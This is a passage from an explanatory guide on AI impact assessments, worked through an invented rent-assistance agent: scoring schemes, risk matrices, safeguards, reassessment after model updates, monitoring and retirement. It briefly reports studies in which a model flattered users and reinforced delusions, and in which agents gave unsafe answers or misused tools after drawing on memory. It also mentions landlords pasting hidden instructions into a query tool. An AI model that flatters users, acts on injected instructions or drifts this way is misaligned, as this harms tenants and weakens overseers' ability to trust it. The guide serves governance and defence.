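Another 41 questions cover mitigation and are worth up to 77 points, with 10 for consultation and 67 for data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Scores up to 25% are Level I (little or no impact), those up to 50% are Level II (moderate), those up to 75% are Level III (high), and those above 75% are Level IV (very high).

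Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, the housing office needs 62 mitigation points for the deduction:

- With 61 points: 93 ÷ 169 ≈ 55.0%, Level III
- With 62 points: 93 × 0.85 = 79.05, and 79.05 ÷ 169 ≈ 46.8%, Level II

### Problems with the points

A department with 61 mitigation points gets the same level as one with none, but the 62nd point takes almost 14 points off the office's risk score. The deduction changes the level only if the risk score is just above a boundary, at roughly 26–29%, 51–59% or 76–88%. A department in one of these ranges has a strong reason to answer one more mitigation question generously. It can earn the deduction without consulting anyone, because the mitigation questions that don't involve consultation are worth 67 points, more than the 62 needed.

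In the original 2019 text of Canada's directive, a Level II system could decide without direct human involvement, but at Level III a person had to make the final decision. Under those rules, the agent could have decided 7,200 applications alone with 61 points but not with 62. A department should check the current text for the duties at each level.

Missing information can have the same effect. The Secretariat tells departments that don't know an answer to select the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for mitigation questions, because a department shouldn't get credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. For risk questions, it makes a system seem safer than the department knows it to be. A risk question is worth 2.6 points on average. If the supplier wouldn't answer five of them, and the true answers would have earned the maximum, the office's score would fall from 93 to 80. That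 is 47% of the maximum score, which is Level II even with no safeguards. Agents are especially prone to this problem because their developers publish so little about safety.

Adding points also lets many small concerns outweigh a serious one. The 20 impact questions cover matters such as rights, health, income and whether harm is reversible. A system with the worst answer to all 20 and no points elsewhere would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, and count as "moderate impact". Although no real system would have these answers, one that uses many kinds of data for a fairly harmless purpose could score higher than one that uses little data to refuse people housing assistance.

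The most serious gap for agents is how little the score depends on what the system can do. The system and algorithm areas together are worth 32 points, or 19% of the total, and they also cover things like who built the system and whether it can explain its output. If the housing agent gained permission to pay landlords, its score would probably rise by only a few points, while each level spans about 42.

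### Problems with the matrix

The Australian matrix avoids some of these problems, since one high rating is enough and uncertainty raises the rating. Its weakness is the wording of its consequence levels, which define minor privacy harm as affecting "a small group of individuals" and major harm as affecting "a large segment of the population". If the agent exposed the data of 120 households out of 12,000, two careful assessors could easily disagree about the level.

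The descriptions also combine how badly people suffer with how many suffer. Under harm to people, minor incidents are isolated and mild, while severe ones are widespread and profound. No level covers a single family that loses its home through an isolated mistake, so the office itself had to define eviction as severe. Some descriptions also include the public's reaction, such as "public outrage" under severe discrimination, so an assessor may underrate harm that people suffer without complaining.

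The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox studied such grids mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox showed that a matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. When the more serious events are also the less frequent ones, as is common, decisions that follow the matrix can be worse than random. The Australian matrix can produce such a reversal. Suppose that "moderate" means 10 households lose their assistance for a month and "major" means 100 do:

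- Almost certain and moderate: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 households on average, rated high
- Unlikely and major: 0.30 × 100 = 30 households on average, rated medium

The medium risk is three times as large as the high one.

### The case for scoring anyway

Without a form, officials would still have to judge which agents are dangerous, but their reasons would be harder to check. All departments that use Canada's questionnaire answer the same questions with the same weights, so a reviewer can see which answers produced a level. Scoring is also fast. According to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*, the Australian state of New South Wales replaced "lengthy, subjective self-assessments" with a framework that sets the level of oversight automatically and could cut an evaluation from days to under half an hour.

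A government with hundreds of systems can also use scores to decide which to examine first. This works best when the scores come from the same version of a questionnaire. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, so a score of 55% on that version may not mean the same as 55% on the current one. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the team in charge calls the tool a work in progress.

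These are good reasons to use a score to decide how much scrutiny an agent needs, but not whether to deploy it, because a percentage doesn't show who would be harmed or whether a cheap safeguard would prevent the harm. If the housing office uses points, it should give the highest score to any risk question answered "unknown", and report risk and mitigation separately. Any severe harm should also put the agent in the top level, whatever its total score.

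### Matching safeguards to harms

A safeguard has to act on the step that causes the harm. Training caseworkers to read the agent's recommendations more critically might look good in an assessment, but it can't stop a wrong letter that no caseworker sees.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* recommends giving agents read-only access by default and letting them send or change something only for the step that needs it. A person should confirm any action that changes another system, unless the action has a demonstrably low impact and staff can easily reverse it. By this test, someone should confirm every refusal and most payments. The guide also recommends limits on how often an agent can act, a way to switch it off from outside, and logs that it can't alter.

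One of the guide's illustrative cases shows why a safeguard needs testing. An agent is supposed only to draft replies to service requests and pass them on, but the software automatically marks a request as resolved after certain replies, so some clients' cases close before they have received the full service. The guide's remedy is to remove the agent's ability to change a request's status, pause the agent automatically if it tries to change one, and test in advance how staff would reopen the cases. The housing office should similarly check whether sending a reminder starts a countdown to closing the file.

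The office might choose these measures:

| Harm | Safeguard | Cost or drawback (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refuses an eligible tenant | It may approve small requests, but only a caseworker may refuse them | About 1,300 hours a year |
| It makes more mistakes in other languages | Caseworkers decide these refusals afresh, without seeing its recommendation | Included in the 1,300 hours |
| A tenant loses the flat during an appeal | The office pays the rent meanwhile if there is an eviction notice | Some money goes to ineligible tenants |
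| It reveals private facts | It reads only nine fields and uses fixed templates for routine letters | Staff write the unusual letters |
| It pays landlords twice | The daily limit falls from $50,000 to $25,000 | Some payments wait a day |
| It fails in a way nobody expected | It starts with 1,000 applications | Other tenants wait longer for the faster service |

The estimate of 1,300 hours is based on the pilot's refusal rates. Of the 7,200 small requests, the agent would recommend refusing about 1,728 in English and 691 in other languages. Checking these refusals would take about 1,325 hours, at 30 minutes for each one in English and 40 minutes for each of the others. The yearly saving would fall from 5,168 hours to about 3,800, which the office can manage with.

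The second safeguard is important because ordinary checks would not close the language gap. If caseworkers caught 60% of the mistakes in every group, wrongful refusals would fall, but eligible people who write in other languages would still be more than four times as likely to be refused.

The new daily limit has to leave room for legitimate payments. If approved small requests average $900, the agent pays about $17,000 on a normal working day, so a limit of $25,000 would rarely delay a payment. Two days of duplicate payments could then cost at most $50,000, which is within the $60,000 the supplier might have to cover.

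### Rating the residual risk

After choosing the safeguards, the office rates both risks again. For evictions, it assumes that caseworkers find 60% of the wrongful refusals, as they did in the test with planted errors, and that paying the rent during appeals prevents 90% of the remaining evictions. If evictions happen independently and n is the number expected in a year, the chance of at least one that year is about 1 − e⁻ⁿ.

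| Safeguards (invented) | Wrongful refusals a year | Expected evictions a year | Chance of at least one | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the new ones | 346 | 6.9 | 99.9% | High |
| Caseworkers check every refusal | 138 | 2.8 | 94% | High |
| The office also pays rent during appeals | 138 | 0.28 | 24% | High |

The safeguards would prevent 96% of the expected evictions, but the rating would stay the same. An office that looked only at the rating might conclude that the safeguards were a waste of money. The office should therefore report the numbers next to the rating.

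For privacy, the agent can no longer put the hospital letter in a routine message, because it doesn't read that field. It might still send one tenant's name and payment date to another tenant's landlord, a minor consequence. The matrix makes a minor risk low only if its likelihood is 30% or less. Over 12,000 runs, this means a disclosure rate p of at most:

1 − (1 − p)¹²'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.30, which gives p ≈ 0.00003, or about 1 in 34,000 runs

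By the rule of three, the office would need about 100,000 failure-free test runs to show this. It can't realistically do that many, so the residual risk is medium. For an agent that handles this many cases, withdrawing a permission is a much more practical way to reach a low rating than more testing.

### Deploy, restrict, delay or refuse

Some organisations set a firm limit on residual risk. Australia's Department of Finance says in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* that it won't approve an AI use whose residual risk is medium or high. If the risk is still uncertain or poorly understood, the department defers deployment.

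Under this rule, the rent-assistance agent would fail on both risks. In the matrix above, every risk with a major or severe consequence is rated above low, however rare it is. An organisation that used the rule with this matrix could therefore never approve an AI system capable of major harm. That works for the Department of Finance, which uses AI mainly for office work and analysis, and not for administrative decisions. It is less suitable for a housing office, because refusing the agent doesn't remove the risk of eviction.

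The office should compare the agent with what would happen without it. Suppose caseworkers working alone would wrongly refuse 1% of applicants with small requests, or 72 a year. With the same payments during appeals, this would lead to about 0.14 evictions a year, half as many as with the agent. The agent would also wrongly refuse 66 more households a year, some of which would borrow money or go without. But tenants would get a decision in two days instead of six weeks. The difference in evictions is about one every seven years, so faster decisions could easily prevent more evictions than the extra mistakes cause, though the office has no evidence yet that they would.

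It has four options:

- Deploy the agent as planned if tests support the residual ratings and tenants are likely to be better off than under the old process.
- Restrict it if most of the harm comes from a few permissions that it can do without.
- Delay it if a test or an answer from the supplier could settle an important question within a few months.
- Refuse it if a grave harm remains that no affordable safeguard can prevent, or if a simpler solution would work as well.

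The office should start with 1,000 applications and remove the agent's power to refuse, which causes most of the harm and isn't needed to speed up approvals. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests setting acceptance criteria that are specific, objective and verifiable. For example, the office could require that caseworkers find at least 80% of planted errors, that wrongful refusals after review stay below 2% of eligible applicants in each common language, and that no letter contains information the recipient doesn't need. If the trial doesn't meet the criteria, the office should delay the wider launch. If the office can't spare caseworkers to check the refusals, it should not deploy the agent at all, because the residual ratings depend on those checks.

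### Who approves

In Australia, the approving officer signs off the assessment, including the inherent ratings. The DTA says this officer may also be the person accountable for the AI use, but the housing office shouldn't allow that. Its head of rent assistance is accountable for the agent and would benefit most from a shorter queue, so the director of housing should make the decision.

According to the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), an Australian agency that gives a use a high inherent rating must report it to its accountable official, with the reasons for the rating, the proposed safeguards and the residual risks. A board or senior executive must oversee the use, and the agency must also report to the DTA if it decides to deploy. For a medium rating, the agency only has to consider such oversight.

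These duties depend on the inherent rating, so an agency can't avoid them by promising good safeguards. In Canada, by contrast, mitigation points can lower a system's level and so reduce the duties. The level determines what kind of peer review a system needs and how much people must be involved in its decisions. Under the 2019 text, the head of the department had to approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, had to approve a Level IV one.

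Canadian departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publish the final result. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme responsible for this, unless the department's head names someone else. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) also requires that official to approve the result. Publication allows outside groups, such as a tenants' association, to question an answer that looks too favourable.

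### Recording disagreement and uncertainty

Choosing the higher rating settles a disagreement safely, but the director also needs to know that people disagreed, and why. Raters should write down their ratings separately before discussing them. Otherwise the first confident speaker may influence the rest, or a general impression of the product may affect every rating, as probably happened to the bank panel that watched vendor demonstrations.

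For each disputed or uncertain rating, the office can record the range of views, the evidence, what would settle the question, and what it will do in the meantime. The entry for privacy might look like this:

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Ratings | Two raters chose medium and one chose high |
| Reason for the higher rating | A caseworker has seen staff confuse tenants with the same name and expects the agent to do so too |
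| Evidence | No disclosures in 300 test runs, which is compatible with up to 120 affected households a year |
| What would settle it | A test with 200 pairs of tenants who share a name |
| Until then | The rating stays high, and a caseworker checks the address on every letter to a landlord |
| Responsible | The head of rent assistance, by 1 March |

The director should receive the caseworker's objection in the caseworker's own words. A summary such as "some concerns about data matching" would leave out the most important detail, which is that the same mistake has already happened in this office.

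## When to repeat the assessment

The director's approval covers the agent that the office tested. Suppose the trial with 1,000 applications in our invented example meets its criteria, and the office launches the agent for all 12,000. Within weeks, the supplier may replace the model or a manager may ask for a higher spending limit, and some of the test results will no longer apply.

A material change is one large enough to make the existing assessment unreliable. It can occur in the agent, in how people use it or in its surroundings. The Alan Turing Institute's *Anticipate impacts* gives new laws, new ways of recording data and shifts in people's behaviour as examples of changes in surroundings. These are easy to overlook because nobody at the office makes them. If a local factory closed, for example, the agent would receive hundreds of applications with redundancy payments, a type of case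 the trial hardly covered.

### What the rules require

An organisation should assess an agent during design, shortly before launch, at scheduled reviews, after a material change, after an incident and when it retires the agent. Three sets of rules cover some of these points:

| Point | Canada (federal departments) | Australia (federal agencies) | EU (FRIA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Complete the questionnaire | Start the assessment | No duty yet |
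| Before launch | Complete it again for the system actually built | Finish the assessment and apply the agreed safeguards | Carry out the FRIA |
| Scheduled review | Required, at intervals the department chooses | At least every 12 months for high-risk uses | No fixed interval |
| After a change | When functionality or scope changes | When scope, usage or operation changes materially | When the deployer considers a listed element out of date |

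The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests reviewing more often if a system handles many cases, affects many people, works in a fast-changing environment or has an impact level of III or IV. The 2021 text of its directive required an update only when functionality or scope changed. Scheduled reviews are an improvement because they can catch changes that nobody reported.

In Australia, agencies must review each high-risk use every year and report to the responsible board or executive on whether the system works as intended and whether the agency is managing the risks. The Digital Transformation Agency also requires agencies to screen an out-of-scope use again after a material change. For instance, the housing office's agent for ordering printer paper would need screening again if it began to order furniture for tenants.

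The European duty depends most on the deployer's own judgement. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, the FRIA applies to the first use, and the deployer must update it if it "considers" that one of the listed elements has changed. A new model version leaves most of those elements unchanged, including the office's procedures and the groups of people affected. It therefore triggers an update only if the office believes the risks have changed, and an office that runs no tests has little reason to think so. The GDPR is somewhat firmer about DPIAs, since it requires a review, where necessary, at least when the risk changes.

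The ISO/IEC standard also covers timing and review, but only as guidance.

### Why a yearly review comes too late

A yearly review suits a system that changes slowly, but an agent can change in a minute when a supplier switches models or an administrator grants a permission. If a flaw appears on a random day and only the yearly review would find it, the flaw will last six months on average. In that time the rent-assistance agent would process 3,600 of the year's 7,200 smaller requests. A monthly test that catches the flaw would cut the average to half a month, or 300 requests.

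The yearly review is still worth keeping for gradual changes, such as caseworkers losing practice, and for changes that everyone missed.

### How much a model can change

Providers can update a model without changing its name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025 that used the same 14 opening prompts and the same programming interface. In each test, a simulated user talked to the model for 20 turns about subjects such as conspiracy theories. In August, the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, as positive behaviour, such as disagreeing or referring the user to help. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. The change was an improvement, but the August results no longer described the model. The model's technical name ended in "latest", so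 customers had some warning that it could change.

A model may change even when its name includes a fixed date. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an identical experiment on one dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026, with eight runs each time. The effect under study was large in May and exactly zero in all eight June runs. The researchers checked the procedure and the model name and concluded that the provider had updated the model without announcing it. However, this is a single case, and a technical fault could also produce a result of exactly zero.

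Some apparent changes in a model's behaviour are due to chance. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safety test the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change in the provider's infrastructure, but a model can also give different answers to the same request. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) cites an earlier study in which unchanged versions of two models gave inconsistent answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. A deployer should therefore run the same version twice before comparing it with a new one, as in the fairness tests.

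Kaplan also trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, to see whether tests would detect the effect. The tests could detect shifts of a few percentage points in particular kinds of behaviour, but a single overall score did not show them. One of the models reasoned step by step before answering, and its answers barely changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the shift was visible with a much smaller share of harmful advice. Kaplan caused these changes deliberately, so they are little evidence of how often commercial updates have such effects. But a supplier might shorten a model's reasoning to save money, and the housing office should treat that as a new model version.

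### How memory changes an agent

An agent's behaviour can also change while the model stays the same. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave office assistants with eight kinds of memory a long series of ordinary emails and requests. After every 200, they tested the assistants on the same 40 requests. They counted an unsafe answer only if the same model answered safely without its memory.

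In simulated work for a medical practice and a university registrar, agents that searched their whole memory broadly reached rates of about 30% to 50%, while agents that relied on recent memory mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Everyday rates would be lower because the researchers had picked requests that caused trouble in a pilot, but randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend. One agent used an old postcode from its memory even though the current email thread contained a correction. A similar error for a tenant would be a payment based on last year's wages.

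Memory can also affect how an agent uses its tools. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored preferences such as impatience or concern about costs in agents' memory, then gave the agents tasks where those preferences didn't apply. Across eight models, the preferences worsened the tool settings at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The researchers had refined the scenarios to provoke this fault, but a note that a tenant "wants a quick answer" might still lead the housing agent to search fewer records at the next renewal.

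### Signs that an assessment is out of date

The office needs a way to notice each kind of change and a list of what to redo:

| Change | Signal that reveals it | Parts to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or setting | The supplier's notice, or different results on a fixed set of test files | Tests of accuracy, privacy and fairness |
| New tool | The access settings no longer match the description | Data flows, security, effects on outsiders |
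| Wider permissions | The same comparison, or payments close to a limit | Largest possible loss, ways to undo an action, risk ratings |
| Less human approval | Reviews get shorter, or caseworkers find fewer planted errors | Human oversight, residual risk |
| Accumulated memory | Answers differ when staff switch the memory off | Privacy, accuracy at renewal, deletion |
| New users | Log-ins from another department, or applications in a new language | Map of affected people, fairness, training |
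| New agents to deal with | Replies arrive within seconds or use identical wording | Security, shared permissions, volume of messages |
| Change in the law | A lawyer's quarterly check | Legal duties, eligibility rules, letters to tenants |

The office's own policy can also go out of date. For example, a policy written for chatbots may have no rule about payments. Nava's *3 gaps in states’ AI governance for public benefits* found that almost none of the US states with written AI policies had a process for revising them.

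### Changes the deployer did not make

Most organisations have a procedure for approving changes to their own software. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that this procedure won't catch a supplier's new model, because nobody inside the organisation has requested a change. Ordinary technical monitoring may miss it too. In an example from *AI Assurance* (2026), a travel assistant stops following its instruction to recommend non-stop flights first. It still answers promptly and without error messages, so the company finds out only when customers become less satisfied.

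The Digital Transformation Agency suggests that agencies use contracts to get information about updates. The housing office could ask for these terms:

- The supplier names the model version, its reasoning setting and the standard instructions, and gives 30 days' notice before changing any of them.
- The office can test the new version during those 30 days and keep the old one for another 60.
- The supplier doesn't change the model and the instructions at the same time. Otherwise, testers can't tell which of the two caused a problem.
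- The supplier may install an urgent security fix immediately, but must report it within one working day.
- The supplier passes on notices from other companies it depends on, such as the model's host.

A small city may not have the bargaining power to get all of this. Even with a good contract, it should run its own tests, because the supplier may not know about a change further up the supply chain.

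### How much to redo

Repeating the full assessment after every change would take too much staff time. Suppose each assessment takes 400 staff hours and the supplier updates the model monthly. Twelve assessments would take 4,800 hours a year, more than the roughly 3,800 hours the agent saves. Staff would probably start copying answers from the previous assessment.

The Urban Institute, a US research organisation, includes a chapter on types of change and the review path in its guide for state and local agencies. Cressman (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook*, also advises teams that can't follow every recommendation to start with those most relevant to the agent's risks, and to record what they left out and why. The housing office could sort changes into three paths of its own:

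- **Test and record:** The agent can do nothing new. Staff run the fixed tests and file the results.
- **Partial reassessment:** A test fails, or the agent gets a new tool or wider permissions. Staff redo the affected parts, and the director approves the change.
- **Full reassessment:** The agent gets a new purpose, or could now cause a severe harm that the office hasn't assessed.

If a test takes ten hours, a partial reassessment takes 60 and the yearly review takes 80, then 12 tests, three partial reassessments and the review would take 380 hours in total, or 10% of the yearly saving.

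As with screening, the person who wants the change shouldn't choose which assessment path it follows. Small changes also add up. Five updates might each alter only 2% of decisions, and each would look harmless compared with the previous version. Staff should compare every new version with both its predecessor and the version that the last full assessment covered.

### A year with the rent-assistance agent

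**Month 3: a model update.** The supplier gives notice of a new version. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of what an update changes:

D = test files with a different outcome under the new version ÷ all test files

The office runs both versions on 300 invented applications. Each outcome is an approval, a request for documents or a referral to a caseworker for possible refusal. The two versions give different outcomes for 24 applications, so D is 8%. When staff ran the old version twice, the outcomes differed for only nine applications (3%), so chance probably doesn't explain the whole change.

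D doesn't show whether the new outcomes are better, so staff read all 24 files. The new version is right in 15 and wrong in nine. Seven of those nine are Korean applications from eligible people whom the agent now refers for refusal. D also can't detect a letter that reveals too much if the outcome stays the same, so staff repeat the disclosure test, which finds nothing.

The office keeps the old version while the supplier works on the fault. If the supplier has not fixed it within the 60 days, caseworkers will decide the Korean applications themselves. *Recursive Governance* recommends suspending an agent until the new version passes validation. Suspension would be right if the office had no access to the old version, but here it would only make tenants wait.

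In month 5, managers want to raise the limit on requests the agent can approve by itself from $1,500 to $3,000. About 3,000 applications a year fall between the two amounts. At the pilot's approval rate, the agent would approve about 2,000 of them, which would save caseworkers 1,000 hours at 30 minutes each.

Changing this setting affects others. If those approvals average $2,200, the agent's payments would rise from about $17,000 to $35,000 per working day, above its daily limit of $25,000. If the office raised that limit to match, it could again lose more to duplicate payments than the supplier has to cover. Wrong approvals can also hurt tenants, because someone who receives $3,000 by mistake may have to pay it back.

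The director delays the change. For two months, the agent records how it would have handled these requests, and caseworkers decide them without seeing its answers. This gives the office about 500 comparisons before it has to decide on the change, with no risk to tenants. Meanwhile, the office's lawyer asks the supplier for a higher liability limit.

In month 8, a new tool would let landlords ask the agent questions. Until now, the agent has only sent them fixed notices about payments. A landlord might ask whether a tenant has lost her job, or paste in text with hidden instructions. Giving the tool access to household files would break the AEPD's "Rule of 2" unless a caseworker checked every reply.

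Staff redo the data-flow map and the security review, and consult the tenants' association. The director approves a narrower tool. Landlords enter a payment reference and see the date and amount of the payment. The tool has no access to household files, and all other questions go to the phone line.

In month 10, the office gets 11 complaints in a fortnight, up from the usual three or so. If complaints arrived independently at that usual rate, 11 or more would come in only about one fortnight in 3,400. Nine of the complaints come from households that took part in the trial and are now renewing their assistance. The agent approved their applications but paid them too little because it used the income in last year's notes instead of the new payslips.

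The monthly checks missed this because they cover only refusals, and these were approvals. The office blocks the agent's access to old notes the same day. Staff then use the original documents to recalculate all 140 renewals to date and find 31 underpaid households, 22 of which had not complained. The office pays all 31 what it owes them, reassesses the agent's memory and adds a sample of approvals to the monthly checks. It doesn't need to repeat the whole assessment, since the cause is clear and the other parts are still valid.

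A review in month 12 would have come after all four events.

### Continuous monitoring and its limits

Because an agent can change at any time, some organisations want to replace periodic assessment with constant monitoring. The World Economic Forum recommends monitoring agents in use to keep their authorisation valid. The Australian Government's addendum on agents requires continuous evaluation, including checks on whether an agent picks the right tool, gives it accurate settings and retrieves the right information from memory. The housing office could automatically compare the access settings with the written description every night, and run the 300 test files every month even if the supplier has announced no changes.

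Monitoring finds problems only in what someone decided to measure, as the underpaid renewals showed. A fixed set of test files also becomes less representative as the applicants change, so *RADE* recommends adding a new set for each update.

False alarms are another cost. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks what an agent retrieves from memory before it answers. It caught 97% to 98% of the unsafe answers, but its published scores imply that roughly half of its warnings were false. The test used requests likely to cause trouble, and in normal work the share of false warnings would be higher. Suppose 1% of the office's 12,000 applications have a memory problem, and a monitor catches 97% of those but also flags 10% of the others:

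- Real problems flagged: 120 × 0.97 ≈ 116
- False alarms: 11,880 × 0.10 = 1,188

Only about one warning in 11 would be real. Checking every warning, at ten minutes each, would take about 217 hours a year. That may be worth it to prevent 116 mistakes, but a caseworker who has just dismissed ten false alarms may also dismiss a real warning.

Monitoring also can't settle whether a risk is acceptable. If it shows that landlords now wait two days longer for their money, the director still has to decide whether that matters. The office should decide in advance which monitoring results will reopen the assessment, and could use the acceptance criteria from the trial for this.

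### Retirement

Switching an agent off can also harm people, so the office needs to do a short final assessment first. The Australian Government's addendum requires agencies to shut down each agent securely, decommission its data and memory, and remove or repurpose its tools and logs.

Before the housing office deletes anything on the agent's last day, staff should copy the records that are still needed to the case file. A tenant with an open appeal, for example, may need the log that shows how the agent read a payslip. Staff should also cancel the agent's passwords and check that they no longer work. The supplier and the model's host should confirm in writing that they have deleted their copies. Unfinished applications need a named caseworker, and the office needs enough trained staff to decide new ones.

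If another agent takes over, the new agent needs its own assessment. The office can reuse the map of affected people and the test files, but it should be careful with the old agent's notes, because a new agent that imported them could repeat last year's income mistakes in its first week.

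## How well impact assessments work and how to judge one

The invented housing office has spent about 400 staff hours on its full assessment and expects to spend another 380 a year keeping it up to date. There is little direct evidence on whether such work prevents harm. Researchers have compared templates, watched people fill them in and read the published results, but they have hardly begun to measure whether organisations that assess their AI systems do less harm than those that don't.

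### Evidence that assessments change anything

*A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) began with 181 documents and identified 38 that gave practical instructions for assessing an AI system. The 38 had some common ground but differed in content, structure and method. Stahl and colleagues concluded that assessments are best understood as a way to stimulate reflection and discussion. Their review covers instructions from 2021 or earlier, and doesn't examine what happened when organisations followed them.

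*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) describes a classroom experiment that tested whether filling in a template changes what people notice. In March 2023, 38 university students worked in small teams, each with a machine learning scientist, a product manager and a user representative. Each team had one 80-minute class to assess an imaginary video chatbot, using a template from the Canadian government, Microsoft or the US government's Chief Information Officers Council. The students answered the same questions before and after the exercise.

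Half of the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent for the product. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and their excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. Some also raised harms that nobody had listed before the exercise, such as job losses. But every team used a template, so an 80-minute discussion without one might have had the same effect. The group was also small, and listing more harms doesn't in itself prevent them.

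At least one assessment seems to have stopped a system. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI) reports that a human rights assessment in Rotterdam found that a fraud detection system should not be used, because of doubts about its transparency and legality. One case can't show how often this happens, and organisations may drop other projects after an unfavourable assessment without outsiders ever hearing of them.

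Canada has required federal departments to publish their assessments since its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019, but many took years to appear. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, counted only five by their 2022–23 review. They gave as reasons the pandemic, the exemption for systems from before April 2020, and the possibility that some departments did not know about the rule. The government had not disciplined anyone under the directive. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada alone had published seven assessments by December 2023, according to its *CIMM* (2023). Kaye, in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, put the total at 22 in August 2024.

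In November 2025 the Canadian government published a register of its AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 entries. The gap between 409 entries and 22 assessments is weak evidence that required assessments were skipped, because the directive covers only systems that make or support administrative decisions, and 44% of the registered systems were still in development.

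Better records would let researchers check whether the problems that a government department predicted were the ones that occurred. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments document complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where staff overrule the system, and that a senior official in each department sign a report confirming compliance. In the EU, the duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) doesn't begin until December 2027, so it has no results to study yet. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) has called for guidance on these assessments and for an evidence base.

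Older kinds of impact assessment offer methods for judging quality. *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* (Skoric, Ghebreab and Sileno) reviews the criteria researchers use to judge privacy, environmental, health and human rights assessments. Many of these criteria concern the process or the report, such as whether the work started early and whether outsiders took part. One framework for privacy assessments rates outcomes separately, which makes sense because an assessment can produce a clear and complete report without protecting anyone's privacy.

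A government could learn much more about how well impact assessments work by first requiring them in randomly chosen agencies. Independent staff could then re-decide a random sample of cases from agencies with and without the requirement, and compare how many people each group had treated wrongly. Counting only the errors that agencies report could mislead, because agencies that assess their systems may also find more of their mistakes.

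### Self-assessment and independent review

The people who write an assessment usually want the system approved. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, describes the FRIA as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting a completed template.

It makes sense for deployers to write their own assessments, because they know how staff will use the system and have to carry out the safeguards. An outside consultant might be more impartial but would depend on the deployer for nearly every fact. It therefore seems best for the deployer to write the assessment and for someone independent to check it.

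Canada requires such a check, which it calls peer review, for systems at impact levels II to IV. The experts can come from government, universities, industry or non-governmental organisations. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, a completed review can give a department confidence in its system and help it comply with the directive. Bitar and colleagues found that the rules at the time didn't specify when a review had to take place or require departments to publish anything about it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that, since amendments in April 2023, departments must publish both the assessment and the review's findings before launch.

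The impact level still depends on the department's own answers, so a department that rates its system too low can avoid the reviewer who would have noticed the underrating. The government could address this by sending reviewers a random sample of Level I assessments each year.

Reviewers also need the right expertise. Two Canadian officials in charge of the questionnaire told Kaye that assessments improve when lawyers and subject experts work on them with technical staff. Early assessments often came from IT departments, whose staff may know little about human rights. This is the officials' impression, not a measurement. ENNHRI similarly fears that organisations will hand the whole FRIA to their data protection officer, who may not be trained to recognise other kinds of harm.

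In the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's course *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, Ioana Tuta of the Danish Institute for Human Rights would also test the team's independence by checking whether it has a mandate to advise against deployment. At the housing office, a reviewer who reports to the head of rent assistance might have the necessary knowledge but would find it hard to recommend against deployment.

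### Box-ticking and unpredictable agents

Forms can encourage people to supply an acceptable answer without thinking about the harm. One student who used the Canadian template complained that many questions only checked whether a procedure existed. A department could write its own procedure, with no rules about what it should contain, and still get credit.

Yet the same experiment shows why forms are useful, because the students noticed what their form prompted them to consider. Five students who used Microsoft's template listed stereotyping among their main concerns afterwards, and nobody else did. Several students with the US template became concerned about children, whom the other two templates didn't mention. But an assessor may overlook any harm the form leaves out, so a good form combines fixed questions with space for harms particular to the system.

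ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns against reducing the FRIA to a checklist or using it to justify a decision already made. The guide divides the work into five phases: planning; assessing and reducing harms; deciding on deployment and reporting publicly; monitoring; and consultation, which runs alongside the other four. Because the deployment decision is part of the process, the organisation can still decide not to deploy the system.

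Agents are harder to assess on paper because nobody can list everything they will do. The students who had to assess a general-purpose chatbot found that all three templates included questions that didn't fit it. One student pointed out that the problems would depend on which industry used the product.

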